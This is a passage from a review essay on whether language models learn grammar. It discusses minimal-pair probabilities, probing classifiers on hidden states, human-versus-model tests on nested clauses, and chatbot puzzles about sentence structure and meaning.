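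The results for the glass of cold water now look unsurprising. "Water cold" is less probable only because it expresses the original message with a mistake, while "cold laptops" is less probable because its message is bizarre, even though it is expressed correctly. The account does not predict which of these should lower the probability more.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the conflict between message and grammar with eight strings formed by choosing between "the" and "a", "moon" and "moons", and "emerge" and "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. People on Earth have more reason to mention the one familiar moon than an unspecified one, and the least reason to mention several. GPT-2's surprisals (lower for more probable strings) were lower on average for the three grammatical strings, but they also tended to be lower for strings with a single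 moon. As a result, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

The result looks like a plain failure on a minimal pair because those two strings differ by only one letter, but the pair does not meet Hu and colleagues' formal definition, even though they count it among the minimal pairs in this small set. The definition requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely slip for the same message that the grammatical string expresses. Someone who wrote "The moon emerge" much more likely meant "The moon emerges", which is also one letter away. A researcher therefore has to judge what the writer of a bad sentence probably meant before scoring a model. This is easy for most agreement errors, but a defender could abuse the freedom by declaring any pair that a model fails to be badly matched, so the account needs to make predictions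 that could turn out false.

### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. They used two base models for each language. The English ones were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters.

Hu and colleagues predicted, first, that the two sentences in a pair would have correlated probabilities, because both reflect the same message. If probability depended on grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability close to zero. The correlation was strong in both languages, and it weakened, as predicted, when the sentences in a pair were less similar in meaning. They estimated this similarity with separate software that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The test was easy to pass, because the two sentences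 in a minimal pair share most of their words, so even a program that used only word frequencies would produce a strong correlation.

The second prediction concerned human judgements. Hu and colleagues assume that how acceptable a sentence sounds depends on the same two things as its probability, though perhaps in different proportions:

acceptability ≈ a · log P(m) + b · (cost of the mistakes)

Here a and b are weights. Within a matched pair the message cancels again, so the gap in acceptability should correlate with the gap in log probability. To test this, Hu and colleagues used published ratings in which people had judged each sentence alone on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Some of the original pairs were poorly matched. One paired a sentence about apples that "fell just a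 short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". So Hu and colleagues dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

In both languages, larger gaps in probability went with larger gaps in the ratings. The correlation should also have weakened as the pairs became less closely matched, and it did in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied too little in how well they matched, that the software measured Chinese meanings less well, or that Chinese judgements reflect slightly different factors. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, against 1,883 in English, so a real trend could easily have gone undetected. But these explanations came after the result, and nobody has tested them.

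The formula for acceptability also suggests how people differ from models. People accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical even though its message is nonsense, so they must give the message little weight when they judge grammar. In a raw probability, message and mistakes count equally. Leivada and colleagues are right that people have an ability that raw probabilities don't capture. On this account, though, the difference lies in how much weight the message gets, and a model could still have learned which strings contain mistakes.

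The third prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up, as the critics had found. Hu and colleagues measured separation with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. The English models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the original pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences, the AUC never exceeded 0.75.

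They also tried four adjusted versions of probability. The most elaborate, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts the log of each word's overall frequency from the word's log probability and averages the results over the sentence. This removes much of the penalty for long sentences and rare words. It was one of the two best measures, along with a simple average per word, but it still did not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. Length and rare words therefore cannot be the only reason cut-offs fail. The obvious remaining candidate is differences in the sentences' content.

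Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences so poorly when nearly everything the models write is grammatical. Their formula suggests an explanation. If ungrammatical sentences have a total probability of 1%, about 99% of the sentences drawn from the model will be grammatical. But the ungrammatical 1% can still include a few very natural mistakes, each more probable than any of millions of correct but odd sentences.

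On this account, even a model with perfect grammatical knowledge would do badly on the cut-off test, so a poor result does not show that models lack such knowledge. It does not show that they have it either, because a model with no notion of grammaticality would also separate sentences poorly. The evidence in the models' favour is still their success on pairs, where the researcher helps by choosing two sentences with the same message. Leivada and colleagues object to this help. They compare it to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a questionnaire about life satisfaction, which may work if one already knows that exactly one of two people has the disorder, but not for a single patient without such information.

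### Looking inside the model

If a model represents grammaticality separately from probability, its internal states may show grammaticality more clearly than its output does. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The model calculates its final probabilities from these lists. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state alone whether the sentence is grammatical.

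For *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained such probes without any human judgements of grammar. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token, to tell originals from damaged copies. They then tested the probes for six base models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, on sentences that linguists had written or collected, which contain much subtler errors. The table gives approximate ranges across the six models.

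| Test | Average log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, sentences pooled (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, sentences from linguistics publications (AUC) | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, sentences from syntax experiments (AUC) | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |

The probe beat probability on all four measures, though its advantage varied with the kind of error. In all six models, the probe did better within pairs on words such as "ever", which need a negative or something similar nearby, and worse on ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader must supply.

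A probe trained on damaged text might only detect text that looks strange. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was considerably worse than probability at telling these apart, as it should be if it mostly tracks grammar. The English-trained probes also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Chinese, and as well or better in Japanese. In Russian, probability scored below 0.5, which means that the ungrammatical sentences tended to be more probable. However, probability was still better than the probes at choosing the grammatical sentence within Dutch pairs.

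Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of a set of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the difference would be (2, 0). The probe would then classify a sentence as grammatical whenever its first number was positive. The same calculation applies to real hidden states, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The probe fits nothing beyond the two averages, so it has little chance to learn grammar itself.

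Li and Kim built these probes from examples in linguistics articles and a textbook, and tested them on the 67 kinds of contrast in BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful if it was at least five percentage points more accurate than probes built with shuffled labels. Probes succeeded on 13% of the contrasts for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. Li and Kim also tested the hidden states word by word. In "These dogs likes to jump", the probes began to detect the error at "likes", the first word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. Probes built from one kind of error often worked on others, though less accurately.

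Li and Kim's most important experiment bears directly on Katzir's claim. To test whether their probes merely detected likely sentences, they built probes from unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that learned probability from these examples would classify probable sentences as ungrammatical. But accuracy hardly changed, and the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points.

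Li and Kim also tested whether the grammar probes were detecting acceptability in general. Probes for one kind of grammatical error also detected another kind in 56% of cases, but grammar probes responded to properties such as plausibility and truth in only 11%. When Li and Kim subtracted whatever these probes shared with probes for the other properties, the grammar probes worked nearly as well as before.

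This evidence makes it hard to maintain that language models have no grasp of the distinction between likely and grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that models acquire the distinction "to some extent". They could also recover much of the information about a sentence's probability from the hidden states, which therefore contain both kinds of information. But the probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the model's probabilities, between 0.09 and 0.47.

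### Single sentences, and what a probe cannot show

The probes provide the judgements of single sentences that the critics had asked for. Each probe scores a sentence without comparing it with a counterpart, and a fixed cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. Wang and colleagues found that their probes judged single sentences more accurately than the same models did when asked, even with worked examples in the prompt.

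The judgements are not very accurate, however. In the five models where Li and Kim found the clearest signal, even the successful English probes averaged only about 67% correct, where guessing would score 50%. Judging sentences by a fixed cut-off was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within pairs. The method may explain some of this, since Li and Kim used a deliberately crude probe on only the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues found that middle layers usually worked best. A more powerful probe might score higher, but it could also learn distinctions that the model does not make. Both studies scored the probes against linguists' labels, so the results do not show whether the probes misjudge the same sentences that speakers do.

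A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information. A hidden state might contain information about whether a sentence is grammatical without that information affecting the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. Li and Kim state that they do not know how a sentence ends up on one side of the boundary or the other, and they have not connected the boundary to any representation of the sentence's structure. This connection is essential in generative linguistics, where a sentence is often ungrammatical because no permitted structure fits it.

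To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for a different property, the language of a text. The researchers find a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes languages, then observe what the model does when they push the states along that direction or remove that component. They also push the states equally far in random directions, because any large disturbance might alter the output. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) applies the method to acceptability. It measures how a model's ratings of general statements change when the researchers push its hidden states along directions for factors such as factuality. However, most of the questions used to find these directions had the same rating scale as the acceptability question, so a direction could partly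 encode the number the model was about to write.

The equivalent experiment for grammaticality would change the model's activations along the probe's direction partway through a sentence and test whether the model became more likely to continue ungrammatically, using random directions as a control. Neither probing study did this. So far, the probes show that the models contain information about grammaticality, but the evidence that grammar affects their predictions comes from the minimal pairs.

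The probes also reveal little about how the models acquired the information. Wang and colleagues studied models trained on 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, and leave open whether a model could learn the distinction from as much language as a child hears. Li and Kim add that training text may include language lessons and linguistics papers, including the paper that introduced BLiMP. A model could therefore have learned something about ungrammatical sentences from discussions of them as well as from ordinary writing. Li and Kim propose repeating the experiments on a model whose training text contains a controlled amount of such discussion.

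## Clauses nested inside clauses

In the *PNAS* study, people judged centre embeddings no better than they would have by guessing, with 47.1% correct. Linguists nevertheless think that speakers know how the construction works. An example from Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, shows why. Start with a short sentence and add one clause at a time:

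- The dog ran away.
- The dog that the cat chased ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

English lets a speaker describe a noun by putting a clause after it. That clause can contain another noun with its own clause, and the grammar sets no limit on how often this can happen. Linguists call this recursion, and many consider it a defining property of human language because it lets a finite grammar produce infinitely many sentences. In centre embedding, each new clause comes between a subject and its verb, as in "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away." The listener has to remember all three subjects and then match them to their verbs in reverse order. A sentence with ten clauses nested this way would have ten subjects before the first verb, so no fixed amount of memory is enough for every sentence the grammar allows.

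Most people get lost in the third sentence. "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" describes the same events in the same number of clauses, but it is easy to follow because each verb comes right after its subject. Many psychologists therefore blame memory. On one account, readers have to link too many distant words at once when they reach the verbs. On another, the nouns they are holding in memory are so alike that they interfere with one another. Readers can even lose track of how many verbs the sentence needs. English speakers tend to accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which has three subjects and only two verbs.

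Linguists therefore count these failures as limits of performance. When researchers compared people and language models directly, they had to decide whether to treat the models' failures the same way.

### A network with room for one subject

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) first examined how a network keeps track of a subject. They used a recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. It had been trained to predict words on about 80 million words of the Italian Wikipedia. In sentences like "The boy next to the women knows", it chose the right verb form 98% of the time. When the subject was plural and the other noun singular, it was right 94% of the time.

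The researchers then switched off the network's 1,300 units one at a time. Switching off one particular unit cut accuracy from 94% to 75%. Across 20 networks of the same design, switching off the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. A few units therefore carried the subject's number across the intervening words. Other units tracked only the number of the most recent noun.

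This suggested that in a nested sentence, the first subject should occupy the long-distance units until its verb arrives. The second subject could then rely only on the short-distance units, which should fail if another noun comes between that subject and its verb. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four constructions and ran a parallel experiment with 61 Italian students. The table gives the results for the second subject and its verb, which are in italics. The hard cases were those in which the two subjects differed in number.

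| Construction (translated from Italian) | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| The son says that *the boy loves* … | almost no errors | few errors |
| The son says that *the friend* next to the boy *knows* … | almost no errors | few errors |
| The son that *the boy observes* avoids … | many errors in the hard cases, but better than chance | more errors, especially in the hard cases |
| The son that *the girl* next to the fathers *loves* avoids … | worse than chance in the hard cases | slightly better than chance in the hard cases (p = 0.028) |

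The below-chance score means that the network's errors were systematic. It usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as Lakretz and colleagues had predicted from its units. They concluded that the network did not process nested sentences in a genuinely recursive way.

People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, as predicted from the network. That prediction was surprising if distance makes agreement hard, because the outer subject is further from its verb. A second prediction failed. Lengthening the inner clause worsened the effect of mismatched subjects in the network, but did not significantly worsen it in people. Even so, researchers had used a network that failed on the hardest sentences to form a hypothesis about people that survived a test, which is what they want from a model system.

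The researchers also considered a less dramatic explanation of the difference, that people and the network have the same kind of limit at different depths. The network may be able to handle one long-distance link at a time and fail on two, while people can handle two and fail on three.

### Three added words

By 2022, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had replaced recurrent networks in most applications. A Transformer has direct access to every earlier word in its input, so it does not depend on a running summary. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested eight Transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2 and two versions of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

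On sentences like "The keys that the man holds are …", the English models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", fewer than the Italian students had made on the same construction. The three smaller GPT-2 models had more trouble with the outer verb, "are", but got it wrong at most 20% of the time. When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are …", accuracy on the inner verb fell from nearly perfect to below chance.

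Three nouns that can each be singular or plural give eight combinations. The GPT-2 models fell below chance on only one of them, in which a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns. RoBERTa also failed on the reverse pattern, a plural inner subject between two singular nouns. All the GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb.

The sudden fall is more telling than the low score, since a system that applied one rule at every level should not collapse because of a short phrase, and the students' performance did not. But the students were reading Italian, and the study's two Italian Transformers did badly even on the short sentences, probably because they had too little training. The researchers therefore drew few conclusions from those two models, and the better models were tested in a different language from the students.

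### Forty practice sentences

The students also had a lot of help. The experimenters told them that some sentences would contain errors and gave them 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions. Each student then judged 540 sentences, built from a small vocabulary, and saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad…") after every answer. The models were given the beginning of a sentence to continue, with no prior indication that the test would involve runs of nested clauses, which are rare in ordinary text.

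Andrew Lampinen, then at Google DeepMind, repeated the test with some help for the models. He used two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarises the results:

| Model | With two examples | With eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | at least as good as people, and better on more complex nesting | significantly better than with two |
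| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | better than people on almost all the nested structures | significantly better than with two |

The improvement from two examples to eight shows the effect of the examples, because the models were otherwise unchanged. The contrast with the 2022 results is weaker evidence of that effect, since both models were also much larger than any GPT-2. Two sentences are far too few to teach English agreement to a system that has not learned it. More plausibly, they indicated the kind of text the model was processing.

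Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that they may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest kinds of sentence. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 61 students, each with one first answer per kind of sentence. But the students' originally reported advantage over the network was small, and they were getting feedback throughout.

People and models also did slightly different tasks, so "better than chance" does not mean the same thing for both. A model chose between two verb forms, so guessing would be right half the time. The students read a whole sentence and said whether anything was wrong with it, and the researchers counted an error when a student missed a wrong verb. A student who noticed nothing might call every sentence correct and miss every wrong verb, while one who was quick to call sentences incorrect would appear skilled.

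### Fair conditions and real people

The psychologist Chaz Firestone had made the general argument in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need the same caution about task demands as tests of infants. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the point, differences in how researchers administer a task can hide what a system is capable of. A difference in scores between people and machines is good evidence of a difference in competence only when both worked under similar constraints.

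Researchers can make the test conditions for people and models more alike in two ways. Lampinen gave the models help similar to what people had received. Researchers could also withhold that help from people, by showing them the start of a nested sentence without warning and asking for the next verb. Millière and Rathkopf treat the nested sentences as a warning, because a difference in conditions looked like a difference in ability.

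However, an example in a prompt is not the same as a practice trial with feedback, and no prompt can make up for the difference in experience between a student and a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. Lampinen removed one advantage that people had, but did not remove the models' main advantage, their greater exposure to language. His result is good evidence of what the trained models can do, but weak evidence about whether they learned it as efficiently as people.

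Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias in the standard against which networks are judged. In tests of syntax, as Millière describes it, the bias would be to expect near-perfect accuracy from a network before crediting it with human-like competence. Lakretz and colleagues avoided the crudest version of this by testing people, and they reported how narrowly the students beat chance. But the 2022 study described the syntax of Transformers as "brittle" compared with that of humans, even though the human result was itself marginal and came from practised readers. Someone who imagines that fluent speakers effortlessly pair each subject with its verb will think the gap much wider than the experiment found.

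Millière adds that critics have to judge people and models by the same standard. If they excuse human errors because something kept people from expressing what they know, they could excuse some of the models' errors for similar reasons. If they instead treat human performance as a close guide to competence, they should also count the errors people make under matched conditions against people.

### Time and paper

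Katzir's reasoning offers a serious reply to this demand for consistency. He excused people but not models because only people recover when they have more time, for instance to reread a sentence. He adds that people's difficulty varies with noise and lack of sleep, as one would expect if the cause is a shortage of resources. His example of a difficult sentence was "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", which confused ChatGPT in 2023 as it confuses people. The students in the Italian experiment saw two words a second and could not look back, so they were working under the kind of pressure Katzir has in mind.

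To answer Katzir, a defender needs a factor that can improve a model's performance without changing what it has learned. Millière and Rathkopf propose computation. They compare a model that has to answer at once to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it with pen and paper. A standard Transformer performs a fixed number of steps before it produces each token, and theoretical work shows that this is too few for many problems that must be solved in sequence. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, it can use them in later ones. Developers now train "reasoning" models to do this, and the same model may fail when it can write only a little intermediate text but succeed when it can write more.

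One experimental model doesn't use written steps. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers, and researchers can choose how many times. In one test sentence, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. Only the number of passes had changed. These repeated passes are the nearest thing to rereading, and the result shows that extra time can help a language model.

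These demonstrations answer Katzir's general claim, but they involve common sense, mathematics and science questions, so they do not show that GPT-2's errors on nested clauses came from too little processing. Lampinen's result does not show this either, because the examples in his prompts add information, whereas time and paper teach a reader nothing new about English. His prompts were more like the instructions given to the students than like time and paper. A more direct test would keep the nested sentence and the prompt the same, vary only the number of processing steps, and check whether errors fell as the steps increased. It would then check whether errors rose again with deeper nesting.

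Limited memory also seems a poor explanation for a Transformer's failures, since a Transformer can consult every word it has read. It fits the recurrent network better, because the outer subject occupied the units that the inner one needed. But Lakretz and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting, and these networks failed on anything deeper. If they had learned a rule that applies at any depth, performance should have worsened gradually as memory filled up. Their failure just beyond the training examples suggests that they had learned a solution for the depths they had seen.

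### Doing better than people

Lappin's review, published in June 2026, follows the research on agreement from simple sentences to complex ones. Agreement is easy in "The students submit a final project." It is harder in "The students who are enrolled in a program in a department where a colleague teaches submit a final project", where three singular nouns separate the subject from its verb. Recurrent networks of 2016 and 2017 did worse as the number of such nouns increased, roughly as people do. Lappin concludes that language models now outperform people on agreement. The evidence for nested clauses comes mainly from Lampinen, whose models were already old by 2026. His most deeply nested sentences went beyond any in the human experiment, so there are no human scores for comparison at those depths.

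*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that this success is itself a failure to match people. People sometimes accept sentences like "The keys on the table is rusty", because the nearby noun "table" interferes with their memory of the subject. Transformers make far fewer such errors. Readers also slow down at the main verb of a deeply nested sentence, and the models' probabilities do not predict this slowdown. Oh and Linzen attribute both differences to short-term memory. A Transformer's record of earlier words does not fade, and it may be able to search for several subjects at once without confusing them.

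The criticism has therefore shifted from models being unable to do what people can to models doing it too well. The two criticisms are consistent if the model is supposed to be a theory of how people process sentences, because such a theory must also predict people's errors. GPT-2 made fewer errors than people on the short nested sentences and more on one kind of long one. But better-than-human performance cannot support the older claim that the models are unable to handle nesting, and it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a system can learn agreement from text.

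Generative linguists have a particular reason not to reject a language model as evidence just because it handles nested clauses better than people do, since their own grammars also exceed human ability. A grammar that allows clauses inside clauses without limit also allows sentences that nobody could follow. Linguists do not count this against the grammar, because they expect a separate account of memory to explain where people stop understanding. A model that handles nesting too well could in principle serve a similar purpose, as long as someone adds an account of those memory limits.

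Researchers have begun to limit models' memory. Oh and Linzen describe experiments that weakened a model's access to very common words, which readers are unlikely to retain. The model's predictions at the main verb of deeply nested sentences then came closer to people's. It is not yet clear which form of forgetting is most human-like, and a limit chosen only because it improves the fit would explain little. A better test would use a memory limit that psychologists have measured independently and check whether the model then fails on the same sentences as people.

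## Puzzles about grammar and meaning put to chatbots

Most of the tests so far have required a model to accept a sentence, rank it against another or continue it. Some of the same critics have also asked chatbots to work out who did what to whom, write sentences that break a rule, and draw diagrams of sentence structure. The chatbots made many mistakes, and the critics concluded that chatbots lack the principles speakers use to combine words into meanings. Newer models do much better on the same puzzles. Researchers still disagree about what the improvement shows and whether a competent speaker needs to be able to solve such puzzles.

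### Who was kissed?

Defenders of language models had objected that judging grammaticality is a special skill, which a model might lack even if it knew the language. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) therefore tested chatbots on answering questions about a text, a task they are built for. In one of the 40 items, the text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no. All the items used common verbs and people's names, with no pronouns or negation.

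Seven chatbots answered the questions, mostly in December 2023. Each answered every question three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to use one word. Taken together, the chatbots did no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Meta's Llama 2 and the open model Falcon 66%, and Google's Bard less than half the time. The 400 people who took the same test averaged about 90% and rarely changed their answers. Some of the chatbots' replies were very odd. Google's Gemini was told that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and was asked whether Franck had been read to. It gave no answer, partly on the grounds that it had no information about what John was reading.

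Dentella and colleagues inferred that the models have no operation for combining meanings according to grammar, and so cannot serve as theories of human cognition. But an average over seven very different systems does not describe any one of them. The researchers anticipated this objection and compared GPT-4 with the best human participants, the 51 who made no mistakes. That comparison shows little, because the other 349 people made at least one mistake.

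Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the questions to 120 new participants. Those who could see the statement and the question together got 85% right. Those who saw the question only after the statement had disappeared got 73%, which was worse than GPT-4. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the second comparison because people normally hear a sentence only once. However, GPT-4 had the whole text available when it answered, so the first comparison seems fairer. In that comparison, people did better than all seven original chatbots but worse than two newer OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-5, which Rakshit and colleagues tested in December 2025.

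The questions were also less simple than they looked. Two fifths of them concerned actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging. If Mary kisses Alice, Alice may well kiss Mary back, but the scoring counted that inference as a mistake. People made more errors on these questions, and so did Bard and Gemini.

Some of the scoring was wrong. For example, the original researchers marked Falcon's reply "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context" as incorrect, although the expected answer was yes. Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to re-mark the 840 free-length replies, and overruled the original mark only where at least 80% of the new markers disagreed with it. This changed 191 marks from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the chatbots' overall score by about 16 percentage points.

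Finally, Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to "Yes" and "No" after each question. The right answer was more probable than the wrong one for every question, although only 66% of the model's replies had been right. As with the grammaticality judgements, the probabilities contained information that the replies did not reliably reflect.

### Twenty-six prompts

Murphy, Leivada and four others set harder tasks in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025). They gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model, then ran each prompt three more times. The model passed the easiest tests, correctly counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" and accepting "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. It did much worse on the tasks in this table.

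| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge 16 sentences from research on syntax | Rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also 3 of the 5 grammatical ones |
| Sort 24 sentences into four levels of acceptability | Put only 1 of the 10 partially acceptable sentences in the right level |
| Judge "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" | Accepted it, although the comparison makes no sense |
| Judge and diagram "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" | Missed the absent verb, and added a second "met" to the diagram |
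| Write a sentence that is clearly ungrammatical | Wrote a surreal but grammatical sentence |
| Write two sentences with different errors, the second caused by the grammar of the first | Failed, even after three corrections |

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the model cannot reliably separate structure from meaning. They described this limit as a "stubbornly resilient wall" that more computing power alone will not easily overcome. They acknowledged that the samples were small, that the diagrams might have failed because of the drawing software, and that they had not given the tasks to people.

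The lack of human scores matters most for sentences known to fool people. Rakshit and colleagues asked participants to rate seven sentences that the critics had used against earlier models, including impossible comparisons and sentences with a missing verb. On six of the seven, the average rating fell on the opposite side of the scale from the linguists' verdict. Some of the verdicts in the 2025 study also depend on readings that take ingenuity to find. Murphy and colleagues marked the model wrong for rejecting "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they consider grammatical because Saul could be the prize, perhaps a pet or a robot.

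These points do not excuse the model's failure to write an ungrammatical sentence. As Murphy and colleagues say, a person could just list random words. The model seems to have confused strange meaning with bad grammar, which is a weakness in following instructions about language. It is less clear that the model's grammar is weak, since it had correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in another task.

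### The five-year-old and the parse tree

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan calls it "absurd" to infer from a badly drawn diagram that a model lacks the principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan's five-year-old speaks very competently but cannot draw a parse tree, the branching diagram linguists use to show how words group into phrases, or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Lupyan writes, "What counts is use!", and argues that if a model can use language well enough to pass for a person without conforming to a particular syntactic theory, that is a problem for the theory.

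This is a good reply to the tasks that require training in linguistics, because most adults could not draw the diagrams either, and few would know how to respond if asked for two sentences whose errors are causally linked. It is a poor reply to the comprehension test, because understanding who kissed whom is part of using a language. To answer that test, defenders needed evidence that the models understood the sentences, which Rakshit and colleagues later supplied.

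Lupyan's argument also limits what defenders can claim. If a speaker can know a language without being able to analyse it, a chatbot's success at analysis is not good evidence that it knows the language. Futrell and Mahowald recognise this when they suggest that a model may use an entirely different system for explicit questions about language than for ordinary text.

### Glarts

Murphy and colleagues also tried the sentence about dogs with an invented word. They told the model to treat "glart" both as the name of imaginary aliens and as a word for the act of pleasing. Then they asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The model answered yes, but the expected answer was no.

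Readers can check the answer by counting nouns and verbs. On the intended reading, "glarts" is a plural noun and "glart" is a verb that needs an object. The simplest sentence, "Glarts glart glarts", has two nouns and one verb. Each relative clause, as in "glarts that glarts glart", adds one noun and one verb, so a sentence of this kind always has one more noun than verbs. The string in the test has four nouns and two verbs, which is one noun too many.

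Futrell and Mahowald write that even as professional linguists they were unsure how to answer. The instructions do not specify whether a word for an action can serve as a verb, whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They acknowledge that they picked an unusually fanciful prompt from the study. They report that when they tried it on newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. Its answer included the caveat that the roles would be different if "glart" worked like the verb in the Spanish "me gusta", where the thing that pleases is the subject.

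The retest is only an anecdote, as Futrell and Mahowald more or less say, since they do not generally endorse judging models by single prompts. They also may not have repeated the test exactly, because the string printed in their article differs from the original. The intended answer is still no, since the string has five words, four of them nouns. The critics' evidence from glarts, which consisted of two strings, was hardly stronger.

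The "As Good As It Gets Assumption" is Futrell and Mahowald's name for the mistake of treating the limits of current models, or of current research on them, as limits in principle. Their example is a 1987 neural network that learned English past tenses. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized it at length for representing each word as an unordered collection of sound features. The criticism was valid, but later networks represented words differently.

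The claim about a stubborn wall comes close to this mistake, since it rests mainly on the failures of one small model. Later success does not strictly refute it, because Murphy and colleagues said that more computing power would not be enough, and developers have also changed how they train models. The history of the past-tense network does not show that every present failure will disappear, and Futrell and Mahowald do not claim that all of them will. They want researchers to test which limits last, and say that a lasting one would be informative.

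### Seen before, or specially trained

The critics can answer that newer models had seen the test, a worry that Dentella and colleagues had already raised about GPT-4. The models may also have seen the glart prompt, since an early version of the study, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, appeared in February 2025, more than a year before Futrell and Mahowald reported their retest. Claude's remark about Spanish goes beyond the critics' explanation of why the string is ungrammatical, so Claude was probably not just repeating that explanation, but outsiders cannot check its training text.

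Testing new items would settle the question better than speculating about old ones. A researcher could invent another word, build strings with different numbers of clauses, and add or remove one word from half of them, so that a memorised answer would be of little use. Futrell and Mahowald report no such test.

Exposure explains the comprehension results less well. It might have helped GPT-5, but GPT-4's 83% comes from the critics' own test. Exposure also cannot explain why Llama 2's probabilities were more accurate than its replies, because both came from the same model.

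Dentella and colleagues point out that four of their seven chatbots had already been trained with human feedback, which is meant to correct bad answers. If developers also train a model on linguistic analysis, its later success is weak evidence of what a system can learn just by predicting text. The skill could still be real, since linguistics students also learn to draw syntax trees from teachers who correct their mistakes. Training on the test items themselves, however, would undermine the result.

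Futrell and Mahowald accept that closed models are a problem for science and recommend open ones such as Pythia and OLMo. Researchers can inspect the training text of these models and check whether it contains a test sentence before drawing conclusions from a correct answer. However, closed models have recently achieved the best scores on explicit analysis.

### What further training adds

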